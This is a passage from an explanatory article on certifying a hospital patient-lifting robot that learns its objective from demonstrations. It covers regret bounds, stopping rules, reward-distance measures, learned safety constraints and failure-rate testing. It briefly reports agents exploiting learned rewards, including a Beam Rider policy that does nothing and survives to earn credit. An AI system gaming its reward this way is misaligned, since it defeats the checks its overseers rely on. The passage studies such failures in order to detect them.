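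If the hospital tolerates 10 points, neither lift passes. But one recorded choice showing that w is above 3, such as the 50-second lift described earlier, would make the gentle lift best under every remaining value of w. Its bound would then fall from 22 points to zero.

### How the bound performed in simulation

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random 9 × 9 grid worlds, each with eight kinds of terrain. An agent had to learn from demonstrations which kinds to avoid, and 30% of the time it did not move in the direction it chose. The agent's policy came from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, so the researchers could compare their bound directly with the one from Syed and Schapire's formula.

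| Demonstrations | Brown and Niekum's bound | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

Regret in these worlds cannot exceed 10, so the older bound is no help with so few demonstrations. Brown and Niekum calculate that the older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.937, which their method reached with one. (The formula in their appendix gives about 11,800 for these settings, which is also impractical.) Brown and Niekum's bound was at least as high as the true regret in 98% of the worlds.

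The researchers also tested whether the bound works for policies that did not come from these demonstrations. They took the best policy for each world and made it choose wrong actions in up to 64 of the 81 squares. With nine demonstrations, the bound held more than 95% of the time. With one, it became less reliable as the policies got worse, unless the researchers set it to cover 99% of plausible objectives.

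The researchers used a simulated driving task to test whether the bound could rank policies. They applied it to three policies, using one demonstration of driving without collisions.

| Policy | Average collisions | Brown and Niekum's bound | Bound from feature totals alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
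| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

Brown and Niekum's bound ranked the policies correctly. The simpler bound ranked the safe policy last, because its lane use differed most from the demonstration's. But certification also requires a pass mark, which a ranking does not supply. The bound for the policy that ignored traffic was only 0.24 above the safe policy's, so a pass mark of 1.1 would have certified both.

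The method failed when the researchers overestimated the expert. They made the simulated expert act at random 20% of the time and tried several values of c. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds. At c = 50, which treats the expert as nearly perfect, the bound was often lower than the true regret because the method treated the expert's mistakes as evidence of its objective. Earlier researchers had commonly used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations, a range that includes 50.

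### When to stop collecting

If a bound falls as demonstrations arrive, a robot's makers can also use it to decide when they have enough. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) turned such a bound into a stopping rule in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. After each demonstration, the robot updates the posterior, computes its best guess at a policy and calculates the bound. It stops asking for more demonstrations once the bound is no higher than a chosen threshold.

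Raw regret depends on the units of the objective, so they divided it by the gap between the best policy and a random one. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than random. This makes thresholds easier to compare across tasks, but the scale works poorly for dangerous tasks. Suppose the best lift has a penalty of 50 points and random movements, which would probably injure the patient, have a penalty of 1,000. A threshold of 0.1 would accept a lift with a penalty of 145, nearly three times the best.

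For a set of grid worlds with four features, the older formulas require 1,624,056 demonstrations (Abbeel and Ng) and 3,654,126 (Syed and Schapire) at a threshold of 0.1. Even at 0.5, halfway to random, they require 64,963 and 146,166. In a separate test on 5 × 5 grids, the new bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. Each demonstration in that test was a single action in a single square, whereas the older formulas count whole journeys, so the comparison, if anything, understates the saving.

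The saving looks smaller as a share of the task. A version of the rule that measured improvement over an existing policy needed an expert action in about 67% of the situations in the grid and driving tasks, and Trinh and colleagues report that the regret version needed a similar share. A nurse could not demonstrate two-thirds of the situations a lifting robot might meet. The results were more encouraging in the two tasks with continuous movement, where about six full demonstrations were enough. Letting the robot choose the situation for the next demonstration cut the number needed in the grid and driving tasks by 13%.

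The rule tolerated some suboptimal demonstrations. The error that matters most to a certifier is stopping while the true regret is still above the threshold. The rate of this error stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

Trinh and colleagues also tried the rule with 11 people, who taught a simulated agent through a web page. The participants made suboptimal choices 14% of the time in the grid world and 8% in the driving task. The rule stopped after they had covered 22% and 25% of the situations, far fewer than with simulated teachers, probably because people chose more informative examples. Participants rated the resulting policies 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5, higher than for two simpler stopping rules, but the differences were not statistically significant. They also had an advantage over nurses because they started with the objective as a list of weights, which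 they either received or wrote themselves using the same features as the robot.

How long such a process could take in the worst case is a separate matter. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first limit on the expected number of demonstrations for a robot that chooses what to ask and an expert who makes mistakes. If no policy meets the target yet, there must be a situation in which the robot's choice could easily be much worse than another. Watching the expert there provides at least a certain amount of information. The uncertainty at the start is finite, so the questions must come to an end. With S situations and A actions, the expected number is at most

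4h × A²(A − 1)³ × S / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²)

where h is the initial uncertainty, which is at most ln 3 × S × A(A − 1). For a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, β = 4, and a target of regret below 0.1 with 90% probability, this comes to about 1.5 trillion. In experiments on 10 × 10 grids, a variant of the method reached the same target by about the fiftieth question. The theorem shows that the process ends, but it is useless for planning how many nurses to book.

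Bajgar and colleagues also found that badly chosen questions can stop a machine from learning. An earlier method asked about situations where it could not predict the expert's action. In one test world, it asked forever about a square where every action was equally good. A lifting robot with this fault might keep asking a nurse which of two equally good handholds to use.

### From grids to camera images

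Brown and Niekum's method has to solve a planning problem for every objective it samples. This is quick on a grid, but for an Atari video game, one sample would take more than ten hours on a powerful graphics processor. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. It avoids planning by using people's rankings of demonstrations. An objective is plausible if it gives higher-ranked demonstrations higher total scores, which a computer can check by addition. A neural network first compresses each image into 64 features, and the method then infers only their weights.

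With 12 ranked demonstrations per game, Bayesian REX learned to beat the best demonstration in all five games tested. Its bounds also exposed a policy that exploited the learned objective. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the researchers tested a policy that did nothing. It scored no points but survived until the emulator timed out, and many of the plausible objectives gave a little credit for every moment of survival. Its average predicted score was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four ordinary policies, so it would have ranked first on the average. But its pessimistic score, the value it exceeded under 95% of the plausible objectives, was −1,557, compared with 7.9 for the worst ordinary policy.

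The bound can also lead a certifier to reject a good policy. In Breakout, a policy that the method learned scored 401 points, but its pessimistic score was −370, below the 1.0 of a policy that never released the ball. The demonstrations scored at most 32 points, so they contained little evidence about play this skilled. After the researchers added one recording of each policy to the ranking, the learned policy's pessimistic score rose to 289 and the other policy's fell to −13.5. A bad bound is therefore sometimes a reason for a certifier to collect a specific demonstration rather than reject the robot.

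Bayesian REX is not an obvious choice for the lifting robot. Classical Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better than it in grid worlds with more than five near-perfect, unranked demonstrations. Bayesian REX also needs rankings, which require worse lifts to compare with good ones, and nurses should perform the worse lifts only on mannequins. Its 64 features come from a neural network, so nobody can read through them to check whether dignity is included.

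A newer method uses ordinary demonstrations and still avoids repeated planning. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) estimate a range for the long-run value of each action, then calculate the objective from those values, which is much easier than calculating the values from an objective. In tests on 100 random grid worlds with five short demonstrations each, ranges meant to contain the true reward 90% of the time did so 90% of the time. The ranges from an earlier fast method did so only 52% of the time, which would have left a certifier who relied on them badly overconfident.

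The new method is less accurate about unlikely objectives, which are the ones that matter for a value-at-risk bound. Policies designed to do well in the worst 10% of cases scored 49.7 in those cases with the new method and 62.1 with a slow, more exact method, where 100 is the best possible score under the true objective. The new method also learned two Atari games from screen images, with 20 demonstrations each, but the researchers checked the accuracy of its ranges only in the grid worlds.

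### What a certifier has to accept

All these bounds depend on the list of features, but the older guarantees at least include a term for errors in that list. In Syed and Schapire's formula, the tolerance must exceed 2r/(1 − γ), where r is the largest gap, in any situation, between the true reward and the best estimate the features allow. If r is 0.05 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, this term is 1 point. That equals the whole tolerance in the table above, so no number of demonstrations would be enough. Brown and Niekum's bound has no such term, so if dignity is missing from the list, the bound can approach zero even for a robot that humiliates its patients.

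The prior matters most when demonstrations are few. Suppose the nurse has made only her first choice, which shows that w is above 1, and the designer considers every value up to some limit equally likely. With a limit of 10, the gentle lift for the heavier patient has a bound of 18 points. With a limit of 100 and the same robot, patient and evidence, the bound is zero, because the gentle lift is better under nearly all the values the designer allowed. Brown and Niekum avoid an arbitrary limit by making the sizes of the weights add up to 1, but treating all such weights as equally likely is still a choice, and they left other priors to future work.

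The grid-world tests could not have revealed a bad prior, because the true weights for each world were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. The 98% success rate is good evidence that the calculation works when the prior is right. But nurses' objectives do not come from a uniform distribution, and nobody knows what distribution they do come from.

The rationality parameter c is a similar choice, and a wrong value can cause failures like the one at c = 50. Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating it in a calibration stage before collecting demonstrations. A certifier could also require bounds for several values of c and use the highest bound. This would not cover systematic errors such as hurrying, which no value of c describes.

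The calculation also needs a model of how the world responds to actions. To judge a nurse's choice, the computer has to work out what would have happened if she had chosen differently, and to compute regret it has to find the best possible lift under each objective. The model was exact in the grid worlds, but for a patient it would be a simulation of a body, a mattress and a sheet. Errors in the simulation would affect both the inferred objectives and the regret, and the bound would not reveal them.

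Even if all of this is right, a robot could pass a strict threshold on regret and still drop patients at a rate no hospital would accept, because regret is an average over lifts. If a robot drops one patient in 10,000 lifts and each drop has a penalty of 1,000 points, the drops add only 0.1 points to its average penalty, less than being a fifth of a second slower on every lift would add. The 95% in the bound does not prevent this, because it applies to objectives, not lifts.

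The bound also doesn't reflect how badly the robot would do under the remaining 5% of plausible objectives. Brown and Niekum point out that the same procedure could use other measures of risk. One is conditional value-at-risk, which averages over the worst cases and so depends on how bad they are. A certifier could likewise replace average regret with the regret in the worst 1% of lifts. Both changes seem worth making for a lifting robot, although they require the posterior and the simulation to be more accurate about rare cases. Inference from demonstrations can't establish whether the finished robot drops one patient in 10,000, so that has to be tested.

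### Can a pretrained model serve as the prior?

A well-informed prior would reduce the number of demonstrations needed, and large pretrained robot models seem to contain a lot of relevant information. *Hand2Robot* (2026), for example, adapted a pretrained model to each task with 20 human demonstrations and 80 copies of them with different lighting and camera positions. The copies may help the robot to see, but they contain no new human choices. Entering all 100 into Brown and Niekum's formula would count every choice five times and make the bound too tight.

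Using the pretrained model as a prior is difficult because a prior has to assign probabilities to objectives, and these models output actions. An examiner could look for objectives that explain the model's actions, but many would fit, for the same reasons that many fit a nurse's actions. A more direct approach would be to ask a language model to propose weights for pressure and time, but the examiner would need to attach a realistic range of uncertainty to its answers.

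As with the robot models described earlier, good benchmark performance with little data does not show that a model has learned what people want, because benchmarks define the job in advance. *ReSkill* (2026) describes an AI agent that develops programs for robots to reach predefined goals, such as a finished tower of blocks. On multi-stage tasks, seeing one demonstration cut the time to its first success from 3.6 hours to 0.7 hours in one case and 1.5 hours in another. But across four tasks, its best programs performed about equally well with and without a demonstration, succeeding in 6 to 8 of 8 trials.

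A confident prior can also be wrong, and correcting it takes extra demonstrations. Suppose there are only two possible objectives, one that prioritises pressure and one that prioritises time, and each demonstration is three times as likely under the pressure objective. Starting from even odds, three demonstrations make the pressure objective more than 95% probable. If the pretrained model starts at 99 to 1 in favour of time, it takes seven. If it starts at 19 to 1 in favour of pressure, the robot is already at 95% with no demonstrations, and its certificate would rest entirely on the pretraining data.

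Researchers could test whether this trust in the prior is justified by using interviews and structured choices between lifts, or some other method, to find out what matters to staff on many wards, then checking how often the model's 90% ranges contain the answers. None of the studies above did this for a pretrained model. Until somebody does, a certifier should also ask for the bound under a broad prior, and treat any large difference between the two bounds as a reason to record more demonstrations.

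## Can an examiner test the learned objective itself?

An examiner using Brown and Niekum's bound judges a robot through the demonstrations it learned from, but might prefer to test the finished robot directly. Researchers have designed such tests for learned objectives, and some of them are short and exact in small simulated worlds. Most of the tests need a reference, meaning an objective or a set of answers known to be right, and nobody has written one down for lifting patients.

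### A short examination

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown and colleagues looked for the smallest test that separates aligned robots from misaligned ones. They call a robot's policy π ε-aligned if, in every situation s,

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

V*(s) is the highest value any policy could reach from s, and V^π(s) is the value the robot reaches, both scored by the human's objective. If ε is zero, the robot is exactly aligned. The left-hand side is regret, which must be small from every situation, not just on average over the usual starting points. A robot that lifts well but recovers badly from a rare slip could pass Brown and Niekum's bound but would fail this definition.

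An examiner only needs to find out whether the robot's objective leads to the right choices, not exactly what that objective is. In the earlier example, suppose the examiner knows that the nurse's w, the penalty for each newton of excess force, is 4. The examiner asks the robot to choose between the two lifts for the heavier patient. The right answer is the gentle lift, which the robot will choose only if its own w is above 2.67. The examiner then asks it to choose between a lift that takes 50 seconds with no excess force and one that takes 20 seconds with 5 newtons of excess. The right answer this time is the quick lift, which the robot will choose only if its w is below 6. If the robot will face only these two trade-offs, any w between 2.67 and 6 is good enough.

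With more features, the robot's weights must satisfy strict versions of the inequalities described earlier for the consistent reward set. Every best action must score higher than every worse one, which excludes the objective that scores everything zero. Brown and colleagues prove that an examiner can check these inequalities with any of four kinds of question.

| What the examiner asks the robot for | Questions needed with k features |
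|---|---|
| Its weights | 1 |
| Its reward in particular situations | At most k |
| Its long-run values for situations and actions | At most k(d + 1), where d is the most situations one action can lead to |
| Which of two runs it scores higher | Grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required |

In a small grid world with an island, two comparisons were enough to verify any robot. One checked that the robot would rather reach the goal than wander, and the other that it would rather cross land than water.

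The proof assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always picks a best action for some objective. This lets an examiner predict behaviour that the test doesn't cover. The assumption doesn't help with a robot that copies demonstrations, which has no weights to report. It can also be false for a robot that has inferred the right objective but plans badly.

The proof also assumes that the robot's and the human's objectives are weighted sums of the same features. Brown and colleagues point out that the features can come from a neural network, and that some robots can detect when their features do not explain what a person does and ask about what is missing. But the test cannot detect a feature that is missing from both the robot's list and the human's.

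### Why actions alone are not enough

Many robots cannot report rewards or compare runs, so an examiner can only put them in a situation and watch. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such observations can establish exact alignment, because a robot may choose its actions at random. Suppose a robot takes the wrong grip on a shoulder one time in 100. It would still have a 37% chance of passing 100 trials, and more trials would lower that chance but never to zero. If the examiner can see the probability of each action, they can check every situation in turn, but only if the number of situations is finite, which it isn't for a robot arm because the arm moves continuously.

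The researchers also tried rules of thumb for deciding where to test. One picks situations in which the best action is much better than the average one. Another tests the robot along a few runs chosen to reveal as much as possible about the objective, and it was the most accurate in random grid worlds. By design, these tests never fail an exactly aligned robot, but they can pass a misaligned one, which a certifier would consider the worse error.

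### Two artificial worlds

A robot that passes on one ward may still fail on another, as the example of the smoother sheets showed. Brown and colleagues devised a test that avoids this problem if the examiner can build any simulated world. In that world, the robot can either stay in its current ordinary situation or take a gamble that leads to the best situation with probability α and the worst with probability 1 − α. Health economists use similar questions, called standard gambles, to measure how people value different states of health.

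If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the human gives 0.7 to a patient sitting on the edge of the bed, a robot that agrees should gamble when α is above 0.7 and stay when it is below. In one world, the examiner sets α a small margin below the human's score for each situation, and in the other, a small margin above it. A robot that always stays in the first world and always gambles in the second must score every situation within that margin of the human's score.

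The margin is ε(1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 if ε is 1 and γ is 0.9. A robot that passes is ε-aligned in any world with the same situations and the same human objective, even if the physics differs. Because the objective here scores only situations, the penalty for a slip cannot be included in the penalty for a pull, as it was with the sheets.

This test is hard to use in practice. The examiner has to see the robot's choice in every situation, so a task with 1,000 situations needs nearly 2,000 answers. The robot has to make new plans for worlds unlike any hospital, which a copied policy cannot do. The proof also excludes a robot that is indifferent to everything, which could give the right answers by luck. Finally, the human must already have a score for every situation.

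### Measuring the distance between two objectives

An examiner who can read the robot's objective and has a reference objective could compare the two directly, but not by subtracting one from the other. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying every reward by a large constant greatly changes the numbers without changing any choice. An objective whose rewards are all close to zero is also numerically close to its exact reverse, even though the two lead to opposite behaviour.

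The usual alternative is to let a robot optimise the learned objective, then score its behaviour with the reference objective. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, identified two ways this can mislead. The planning algorithm may fail, which makes a good objective look bad, or the test setting may not expose the flaws in a bad one. To adapt their example, suppose nurses prefer a hoist to a slide sheet, and a slide sheet to pulling on the patient's arms, but the robot has learned to rank pulling second. A test with a working hoist would not reveal the error, but if the hoist broke, the robot would pull on the patient's arms instead of using the slide sheet.

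Their own measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), needs no planning. It first removes shaping, the bonuses that cancel over a whole lift:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are random situations and A is a random action. The averages estimate the bonus attached to each situation and cancel it, so two objectives that differ only by shaping come out the same. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted objectives over a sample of movements and converts it to a distance:

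D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

D is 0 for perfectly correlated objectives and 1 for exact opposites. It is a pseudometric rather than a true distance because it can be 0 for objectives with different numerical values. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes this property as highly important for recognising objectives that lead to the same behaviour.

A small D limits the regret of a robot that plans perfectly with the learned objective:

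regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the overall size of the reference rewards. K is large if the robot often makes movements that are rare in the sample. Suppose γ is 0.9, ‖R‖ is 0.5 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 20. Two objectives with a correlation of 0.9998 have a D of 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.8K. At K = 25 the bound equals the maximum regret of 20, so it guarantees nothing. For a sample spread evenly over 1,000 situations and 10 actions, the general limit on K is 10 million.

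EPIC also has to score movements between randomly paired situations, and many of these movements are impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. No training data contain such a movement, so a learned objective's score for it is arbitrary. The paper's measure, DARD, uses a model of the environment to keep the movements it scores close to possible ones. In two simulated tasks, it predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. For the lifting robot, DARD would need a model of how a body moves on a mattress.

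STARC also ignores differences in how two objectives spread a reward over the possible outcomes of an action. It therefore treats the two objectives in the bed-sheet example as identical on the original ward but not on the ward with smoother sheets, so the examiner has to calculate the distance for the ward where the robot will work.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two objectives rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in finite problems, a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Across 49,152 pairs of objectives in small random worlds, STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

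Estimates of STARC distances become less trustworthy when situations vary continuously. Skalse and colleagues estimated these distances for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target.

| Objective compared with the true one | Expected relation | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| True objective plus shaping | Same behaviour | 0.90 |
| Second, less important target added | Similar | 1.26 |
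| Random | Unrelated | 1.38 |
| True objective reversed | Opposite | 1.71 |

The distances are in the right order, but the first should be zero. The researchers think sampling noise inflated it, since their estimate sums absolute values. An examiner could use such distances to rank candidate objectives, but not to set a pass mark.

### Small errors on the recordings, large errors in use

The standard way to test a machine-learning model is to measure its errors on data it did not train on. Skalse and colleagues object that this shows only how accurate a learned objective is on similar data, and that a robot optimising the objective will produce different data.

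Suppose experts have scored 10,000 recorded moments, 10 of which show someone pulling a patient up by the arm. The learned objective matches the experts' scores except on those 10 moments, which it scores +5 instead of −5. Its average error is only 0.01 points. But a robot that maximises this objective will take every chance to pull on an arm, and the objective will be wrong by 10 points each time. An objective with a small average error on the recordings can therefore still lead to very high regret. Adding more recordings of good lifts would make the average error even smaller.

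One remedy is to include bad behaviour in the data. *Position* (2026) argues for this in reward models for robots, which score each step of a robot's work. In one of the paper's examples, a robot moves an object to the right place but knocks over a bowl on the way. A model that tracked only progress towards the goal would give this run a high score.

Nobody has correct step-by-step scores for such tasks, so the researchers use human judgements from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators run several anonymous policies on the same robot from similar starting positions. They combine people's pairwise comparisons into a ranking, add up the reward model's scores for each run, and check whether the model puts the runs in the same order. This tests reward models on real robot runs, but only those that existing policies have produced. A robot trained to maximise a model's score could find ways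 to raise it that appear in none of those runs.

### Limits learned from safe demonstrations

Nurses who disagree about the best lift may still agree about what nobody should do. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL, a method that infers shared limits without working out what each demonstrator wanted. It assumes that every limit caps a weighted sum of the features' average totals.

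Suppose one nurse's lifts average 20 units of pressure and 6 of shear, the sideways drag on the skin, while another's average 30 and 2. If both nurses respect a limit of the form a × pressure + b × shear ≤ c, so does any mixture of their averages, such as 25 and 4. With more nurses, the mixtures fill a convex shape whose corners are individual nurses' averages. Any policy whose averages fall inside the shape is safe, and a standard algorithm can search inside it for the best policy for a new task.

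Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further information, no larger set can safely be assumed, because the true limits might run along the edges of this one. The method is therefore very cautious. A robot that averaged 20 units of pressure and 2 of shear would fall outside the set, even though it would match the better nurse on each measure. There is some reason for this caution, because light pressure and little drag together might mean a loose grip.

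The safety guarantee does not require the nurses to be rational, which is an advantage over inferring their objective. It does require every demonstrator to be safe, the features to include everything the limits depend on, and the averages to be accurate. With 5 features, 3 limits, 20 nurses and a discount factor of 0.9, the researchers' formula requires 178 recorded lifts from each nurse, or 3,560 in total, to keep any excess over a limit below 1 point with 95% confidence. Each limit applies to a total that cannot exceed 10. Because the limits apply to averages, a robot could stay within them by mixing very gentle lifts with very rough ones.

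In 10 × 10 grid worlds, CoCoRL consistently produced safe policies, while three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning all produced policies that broke the safety limits. CoCoRL's policies were also safe at a simulated road junction, where it needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. The other methods' policies usually avoided crashes there but violated speed limits and safe distances that conflicted with their goals.

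The algorithm sometimes could not find any policy inside CoCoRL's safe set, especially when the set was small, and the car then waited at the junction. Waiting is not such an easy default for a lifting robot, because stopping halfway can leave a patient hanging in its arms.

### Rules that people can read

A convex shape in many dimensions is hard to inspect. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, turn demonstrations into written rules instead. Their algorithm encloses the experts' data in boxes defined by ranges of feature values. It forbids everything outside the boxes and writes this as conditions joined by "and" and "or". In a simple navigation example, the only rule in the final list forbade the robot to have an x-coordinate between 0.1 and 0.7 while its y-coordinate was above 0.3.

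For the lifting robot, the list might include "never lift from a bed lower than 60 centimetres". A nurse who read this would know that staff raise beds to protect their own backs, and could delete the rule. A correlation coefficient would not reveal such a mistake.

Baert and colleagues borrow CoCoRL's reasoning about convex sets, but it does not apply to their method. They state that joining boxes produces a convex set, but this is not always true. Two boxes can form an L, and the point halfway between its ends lies outside both boxes. Their rules also apply to single moments, whereas CoCoRL's proof concerns averages over a whole policy. Experiments support the method, but it lacks CoCoRL's guarantee.

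The experiments also show that the rules depend on the task they came from. In one set, a simulated robot either drove to a goal or pushed a box to it, while avoiding hazards.

| Rules learned from | Rules used for | Reward (higher is better) | Hazard cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driving | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Pushing | Driving | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Pushing | Pushing | 0.6 | 26.2 |
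| Driving | Pushing | 0.6 | 54.5 |

The rules learned from pushing were so strict that the robot achieved almost nothing when driving, and the rules learned from driving doubled the hazard penalty in pushing. A hospital should be wary of reusing rules learned from bed-to-chair transfers when the robot starts turning patients in bed.

Shortening the list could also remove a rule against a rare but serious hazard. The algorithm deletes rules that a robot in training rarely breaks, on the theory that the robot has little to gain by breaking them.

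Box rules cannot express the order of events, but temporal logic can, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One such rule is "keep a hand behind the neck until the trunk is upright". Signal temporal logic, which Manganaris and colleagues also describe, adds measured quantities and time windows, so a rule can require wrist torque to stay below 1 newton-metre for the first five seconds.

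One way to learn such a rule is to choose its form in advance and fit its numbers to the recordings. If the highest torque in nine safe lifts was 0.8, the tightest rule that fits them all is "never above 0.8". A tenth nurse might safely exceed that limit, and nine safe lifts cannot show where harm begins. An examiner who has a rule can try falsification, which means searching for a run in which the robot breaks it. Such a run proves that the robot has a fault, but the robot may still have one if the search finds nothing.

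### Checking a learned policy against a written limit

A written limit is useful even if the robot learns the rest of its objective. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) showed this with an 8 × 8 grid that contained some unsafe squares. Their simulated expert had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe square within 64 steps, but all 10,000 demonstrations avoided them. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learned the goal's location from these runs but nothing about the unsafe squares, and its policy had an 82.6% chance of entering one. Hospitals could easily make the same mistake, since nobody would include a dropped patient in a set of demonstration lifts.

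Zhou and Li wrote the limit in a probabilistic temporal logic, as a requirement such as "the probability of entering an unsafe square within 64 steps is at most 5%". Their algorithm then repeats three steps.

1. Learn an objective from the demonstrations and compute a policy for it.

2. Use a model checker to calculate the probability that the policy enters an unsafe square.

3. If the probability is too high, collect a set of unsafe runs that together exceed the limit. Then learn again, moving away from those runs as well as towards the expert's.

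The final policy's probability was 4.2%, below the 5% limit, so the robot was much safer than the expert. The algorithm needs a safe policy to start from, even a useless one. It then guarantees a policy that meets the limit and behaves at least as much like the expert as the starting policy does. In the worst case, it returns the starting policy.

A second experiment shows that safety can involve a trade-off. A cart had to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps, and the limit applied to tilting the pole more than 20 degrees while the cart was off centre on the same side.

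| Limit on the probability | Calculated probability | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.1% | 165 |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 |

The safest policy let the pole fall without moving the cart far from the centre. It met the specification perfectly but was useless, so a written limit needs validation as much as a learned objective does.

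The calculated probabilities also describe a model of the cart that the researchers built from sampled data, not the simulated cart itself. Size is another obstacle. Each round of learning and checking took about a minute on their largest grid, which had 4,096 situations, and a patient, a bed and two robot arms have far more possible positions.

### Who supplies the right answers?

Each of these tests needs a person to write a limit, approve a rule, vouch for the demonstrators or know the right answers. There would be little need for the robot to learn its objective if an expert could write it down in full.

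Brown and colleagues suggest asking people to compare pairs of runs, inferring an objective from their choices, and building the test from that objective. In a driving simulator, with a simulated person making the choices, the best tests classified every candidate objective correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's choices, accuracy was 72%, which is too low for a certifier to rely on.

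Inferring the reference also brings back the earlier problems with missing features and wrong models of people. But the examiner can at least ask different people. If hurried nurses taught the robot, nurses from another hospital could take their time comparing videos of lifts.

Gleave and colleagues accept that a true objective is rarely available outside benchmarks. They propose training several reward models with different methods or data and checking which ones agree, since a large group of similar models is more likely to be right. This would catch some errors, but models that use the same feature list or learn from the same hurried teachers will probably make the same mistake.

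An examiner can also use an approximate reference objective. If the reference is within an EPIC distance of 0.10 of the true objective, and the robot's objective is within 0.05 of the reference, then the robot's objective is within 0.15 of the true one. Someone must still establish that the reference is within 0.10 of the true objective.

People may find it easier to recognise a wrong objective than to write a correct one. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, designed an audit in which the demonstrator names a situation and the machine shows the reward it assigns there and how much each feature contributed. If the demonstrator rejects this explanation, the machine shows others, based on different objectives that also fit the demonstrations, and the demonstrator picks the closest.

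One example is a driverless car that learned from drivers who stopped for people walking dogs. When the demonstrator asks about such a scene, the explanation gives the dogs very little weight. The demonstrator can then see that the car might not stop for a stray dog, even though no recording contains one.

A nurse could question the lifting robot in the same way about a patient who has started to slide. However, each explanation covers only one situation, and reward shaping can distort it. If the robot's reward included a harmless bonus for sitting the patient up, the explanation would make sitting up look like a goal in itself, and the nurse might reject the robot. Removing the shaping first, as EPIC does, should reduce this distortion.

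An audit can also ignore the objective and judge only behaviour, which would work for copied policies too. In *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, Bharadhwaj (2021) proposed that a panel of people mark each stretch of a robot's behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, and that buyers receive a sheet showing the acceptable share for each task. Bharadhwaj concedes that a fuller version, in which the panel also changes the robot's reward during training, would take too much of people's time. The share also counts a clumsy pause the same as a dropped patient. And a panel that watched 1,000 lifts without seeing a drop could not tell whether the robot drops one patient in 10,000.

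## How much testing would a safety claim need?

A certifier could ignore the robot's objective, make the robot perform many lifts and count failures. This works for any robot, including one that only copies its demonstrations, and it needs no list of features or model of the expert. The number of lifts needed depends on how rare failures have to be.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the robot fails on a fraction p of its lifts, and the result of one lift doesn't affect the next. The chance of n lifts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The certifier can rule out any p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely, which leaves an upper limit:

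(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Lifts without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 29,956 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

The 95% describes the test rather than the robot, and means that a robot with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the run without a failure. Miyake and colleagues' humanoid succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at familiar bed heights, but its failure rate at those heights could still be almost one in ten.

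Showing that a robot drops fewer than one patient in 10,000 takes about 30,000 lifts without a drop. With mannequins this is expensive but possible. Twenty robots that each did a lift every ten minutes, 12 hours a day, would finish in three weeks. If they dropped one mannequin, the total would rise to about 47,400 lifts. Even a robot three times better than required, which drops one patient in 30,000, has only a 37% chance of getting through 29,956 lifts without a drop. For a 95% chance, it would have to drop no more than one patient in about 584,000.

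For failures that can happen at any moment, the same calculation uses hours instead of lifts. Suppose the claim is at most one dangerous failure per million hours, a rate similar to those used for the "performance levels" in robot safety standards. Supporting it takes about 3 million hours of testing without such a failure, which is 342 years for one robot running day and night, or 3.4 years for a hundred robots.

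### Claims that testing cannot reach

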